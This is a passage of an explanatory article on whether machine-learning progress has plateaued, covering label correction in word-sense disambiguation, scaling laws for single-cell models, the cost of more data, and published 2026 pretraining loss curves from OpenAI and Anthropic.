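People labelled both tests before GPT-5.5 existed, so the systems' gains were not simply agreement with the model that relabelled their training data. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a less common sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their most common sense. Too many of the old labels apparently gave a word's most common sense. More labels of the same kind would only have reinforced this one-sided error, which is like the missed diagnoses in the clinic example.

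Changing the architecture helped about as much as changing the labels. On the standard test, BEM gained 3.4 points from new labels. Replacing BEM with LENS gained 3.2 points with the old labels, and making both changes gained 6.0. The old plateau thus had at least two causes, and either change alone gave only a little over half of the combined improvement.

Errors in the test labels also hid some of the progress. When Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers against increasingly corrected labels, its accuracy rose from 85.4% to 95.6%, while ConSeC's rose from 81.8% to 84.9%. This comparison favours GPT-5.5, because in the last round experts reviewed only items on which versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed the label. The retraining results do not have this bias.

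A dispute in biology is less settled. Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026) trained 400 of them on up to 22.2 million cells and found that performance levelled off at a fraction of the size of current datasets. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, suggest that such plateaus appear because the models are too small. They varied model size and data separately in 22 training runs and fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

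$$L(N, D) = 2.90 + \frac{20{,}500}{N^{0.81}} + \frac{4{,}280}{D^{0.57}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of cells processed. The formula predicted the loss of four further runs to within 0.5%. For the smallest model, with 1.31 million parameters, the formula gives a loss floor of 3.13, and the loss falls from 3.33 at 38 million cells to 3.18 at 362 million. The largest model, with 83.9 million parameters, reaches 2.96 at 362 million cells. A study that used only the smallest model could mistake that model's floor for the limit of the data.

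This shows that model size can cause such a plateau, but not that it caused the reported one. By the same formula, at 22.2 million cells the data term is larger than the size term for any model with more than about a million parameters, so extra data should still have helped. But the formula may not apply to the other study's architectures. Sharipov and colleagues also fitted only the pretraining loss, and they acknowledge that a lack of variety in the data could limit performance on biological tasks. In their runs, the loss on cells from a separate benchmark fell early in training and then rose while the main loss kept falling, which suggests a mismatch in the data.

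### What one more doubling costs

Once a team knows the likely cause, it can compare the price of more data with the price of other remedies. If the error above the floor is *cn*⁻ᵇ, doubling the data from *n* examples lowers the error by

$$c\,n^{-b}\,\big(1 - 2^{-b}\big)$$

Each doubling of the training data adds twice as many examples as the previous doubling but gains only 2⁻ᵇ times as much. The number of added examples per percentage point gained therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1+*b*) with every doubling, which is 2.1 for *b* = 0.1 and 2.8 for *b* = 0.5.

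In the hypothetical diagnosis, doubling the data from 200,000 examples at 10 cents a label costs $20,000. Even unlimited data would probably gain the small model no more than half a point, so each point would cost at least $40,000. For the larger model, the team can estimate the gain by training on half of its data. Suppose that going from 100,000 to 200,000 examples lowered the error by one point, and that *b* is 0.3. The next doubling should then gain 0.81 points, at about $25,000 per point, and the one after that 0.66 points, at about $61,000 per point. Mohr and van Rijn point out that the cost of training on the larger set should be counted too. Having three people check the 800 test errors, at 10 cents per label, costs $240. The check keeps the team from buying data to remove 3.2 points of error that no model can remove, though it does not improve the model.

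Word sense disambiguation allows a comparison between adding data and correcting labels. ConSeC's published score on the standard test is 82.0% with SemCor alone as training data and 83.2% with about three times as much labelled data. Relabelling SemCor cost $866, or about 0.4 cents per label, and raised the score of the retrained ConSeC by 2.4 points, twice the gain from the extra data. New examples would also be cheap at that price, so a team could correct its old labels first and then measure whether another doubling of the data still helps.

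## Has the pretraining of language models reached a plateau?

The pretraining loss of the newest language models is lower than ever, according to figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025. But both labs plot loss against time, so their charts don't show whether more data had stopped helping in those years.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity is another name for the network's average loss per token. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

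### The claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported the same month that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall."

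In December, Sutskever gave a different argument at the NeurIPS conference, saying that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains and that companies were refining existing models instead. Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work, recalls in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* disagreeing throughout 2025, believing that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention.

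Nobody outside the labs could check these claims, because the labs kept their losses secret.

### The losses published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants labs to agree on shared limits tied to loss. All the losses are for the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct tokens.

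| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Both work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR later gave a range of four to ten.

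Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then hardly changed for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4's. In Mowshowitz's reading, the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

Anthropic's chief science officer then published the company's own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. It fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 in September with Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

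By these figures, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026. It then fell by about 0.03 a year among released models, or 0.04 if unreleased models are included. This acceleration is much milder than OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's view that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

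*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each lab uses its own text and its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict better.

### Why these are not learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data for a fixed learning method. These charts plot performance against the date, and the method, model size and data all changed from one model to the next.

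Take an invented lab whose learning curve is 0.5 + 0.4(*D*/10)^(−0.2), where *D* is the number of training tokens in trillions.

| Year | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 trillion | 0.900 |
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 0.900 |
| 2025 | 12 trillion | 0.886 |
| 2026 | 100 trillion | 0.752 |

The learning curve is the same smooth power law throughout, even though the loss plotted by year looks like a plateau followed by a breakthrough. A lab that used 10 trillion tokens every year and found a better training method in 2026 could produce the same plot. So could a lab whose old method had reached a floor near 0.9 that only a new design could get below, and of the three labs, only this one had reached a true plateau.

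Several releases can also share one pretrained network. If Anthropic's three Sonnet models did, their identical losses are one measurement plotted three times. Raschka would like to see the OpenAI chart replotted with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the years when OpenAI trained larger models from the years when it didn't.

### What ended the flat stretch?

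GPT-4.5 is the best evidence against a true plateau at OpenAI. It was larger than the models released around it, and its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, in the middle of a period when losses were otherwise flat. The other models therefore stayed near 0.90 for some reason other than a hard floor. But the gain was small, and a team approaching a plateau would also see small gains from much larger runs.

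In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI simply failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. The timing fits METR's breakpoint, and gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat without claiming to know that it is true. The explanation combines larger runs with better methods, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

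Anthropic has given more evidence that training methods have improved. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now matters more to a model's abilities than the size of its training run. McCandlish's figure leaves out the computation that Anthropic uses for experiments and for producing synthetic data, so it doesn't show that progress now takes little computation.

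The shape of OpenAI's curve could instead be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, a concern raised by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may explain part of the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text is cut into fewer, longer tokens, even when the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.877 on the old scale, and the flat stretch would hide some progress. A tokenizer change can't easily explain the fall in 2026, however, because a new tokenizer would have to cut the text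 into 19% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without better prediction.

The test set's small size matters less than its content. Every model is evaluated on the same text, so much of the noise cancels when two models are compared. But that text is all code from a single company, so a lab that put more code into its training mix could lower this loss without getting better at predicting other text. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) covers 585 kinds of text because a model's perplexity on one kind may not carry over to another.

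Choices late in training also affect the loss. Kaplan lists several that make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as how the step size shrinks at the end of a run. Changes to such choices could add bumps to either lab's curve. But Anthropic also found a faster fall in 2026 when it measured its models separately on other text, so the acceleration is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

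### Better data or better models?

Separating the causes requires changing one ingredient at a time. Patel and Han (2026) did this at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose an openly published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe on 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run.

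The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the training texts differed and losses on a fixed test weren't comparable. At the largest budget, better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the computation would have, and better models as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two factors multiply, a 2025 model trained on 2025 text needed about 1/44 of the computation that a 2019 model trained on 2019 text needed for the same score.

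Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Many improvements to models made very large runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, which small experiments don't need. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may be quite different for the models on the OpenAI and Anthropic charts.

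### How abilities can rise while the loss stands still

OpenAI's models improved a lot during the flat years. The table uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures are again from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
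| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Suppose a pretrained network solves a type of problem once in 50 attempts and reinforcement learning raises that to 40 in 50. The published loss doesn't change, because the lab measures it on the pretrained network. Chain of thought doesn't lower the loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges. A model can write out intermediate steps when it answers a question, as in the cup-shuffling task, but not during the prediction test used to measure loss.

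The loss was a better guide when models had little of this later training. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted scores on 12 varied datasets regardless of the size of the model or its training set. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Pachocki makes a similar argument about recent models. He links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further leaps at about 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that nobody predicted in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

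Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models does not come from lower pretraining loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the capability score rose over time about 52% as fast as the score of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture. It may not hold for closed models like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

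Capability scores began improving faster while the loss did not. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of four measures, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that each lab's trend roughly doubled in slope once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic's change came later because it was later to use reinforcement learning at scale.

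The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this skill can drive benchmark scores even when the loss changes little. If they are right, the trend in loss is weak evidence of whether models have stopped improving or are improving faster.

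### How much text is left?

Sutskever's argument about the single internet concerns the supply of data, which could run out while the learning curve is still falling. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) projected in *Will we run out of data?* that the largest training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

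A lab that runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Repeated passes move a model along its training curve and not its learning curve, since they add no examples, but they still lower the loss for a while. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how long this lasts, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as *k* passes over *U* tokens:

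$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/15.4}\right)\right]$$

| Passes | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 58% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. Beyond 40 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing, and the total benefit never exceeds that of having 16.4 times the original text. Under the model-size and data-size formula, with its refitted exponent of 0.366, that much text would still cut the part of the loss due to limited data by 64%. The formula comes from models far smaller than today's, and larger models may memorise repeated text sooner.

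How fast repeated data loses its value also depends on the training method. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so each pass over the same text can hide different tokens. One of these models, trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, overtook a next-token model trained under matched conditions.

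A lab that keeps only its best text has less to train on and must repeat it more often. Patel and Han report that dozens of passes over a small, heavily filtered collection give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They add that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for models of their size, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. Training on this much text uses up the supply sooner.

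Synthetic text might extend the supply of training data. Kang and colleagues found that mixing in rephrased web pages reduced the training needed to reach a given loss, but they tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters. Patel and Han, who didn't test synthetic text, see no sign that it fails. If its benefits turn out to be limited, though, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because a fixed stock of text can be filtered only so much.
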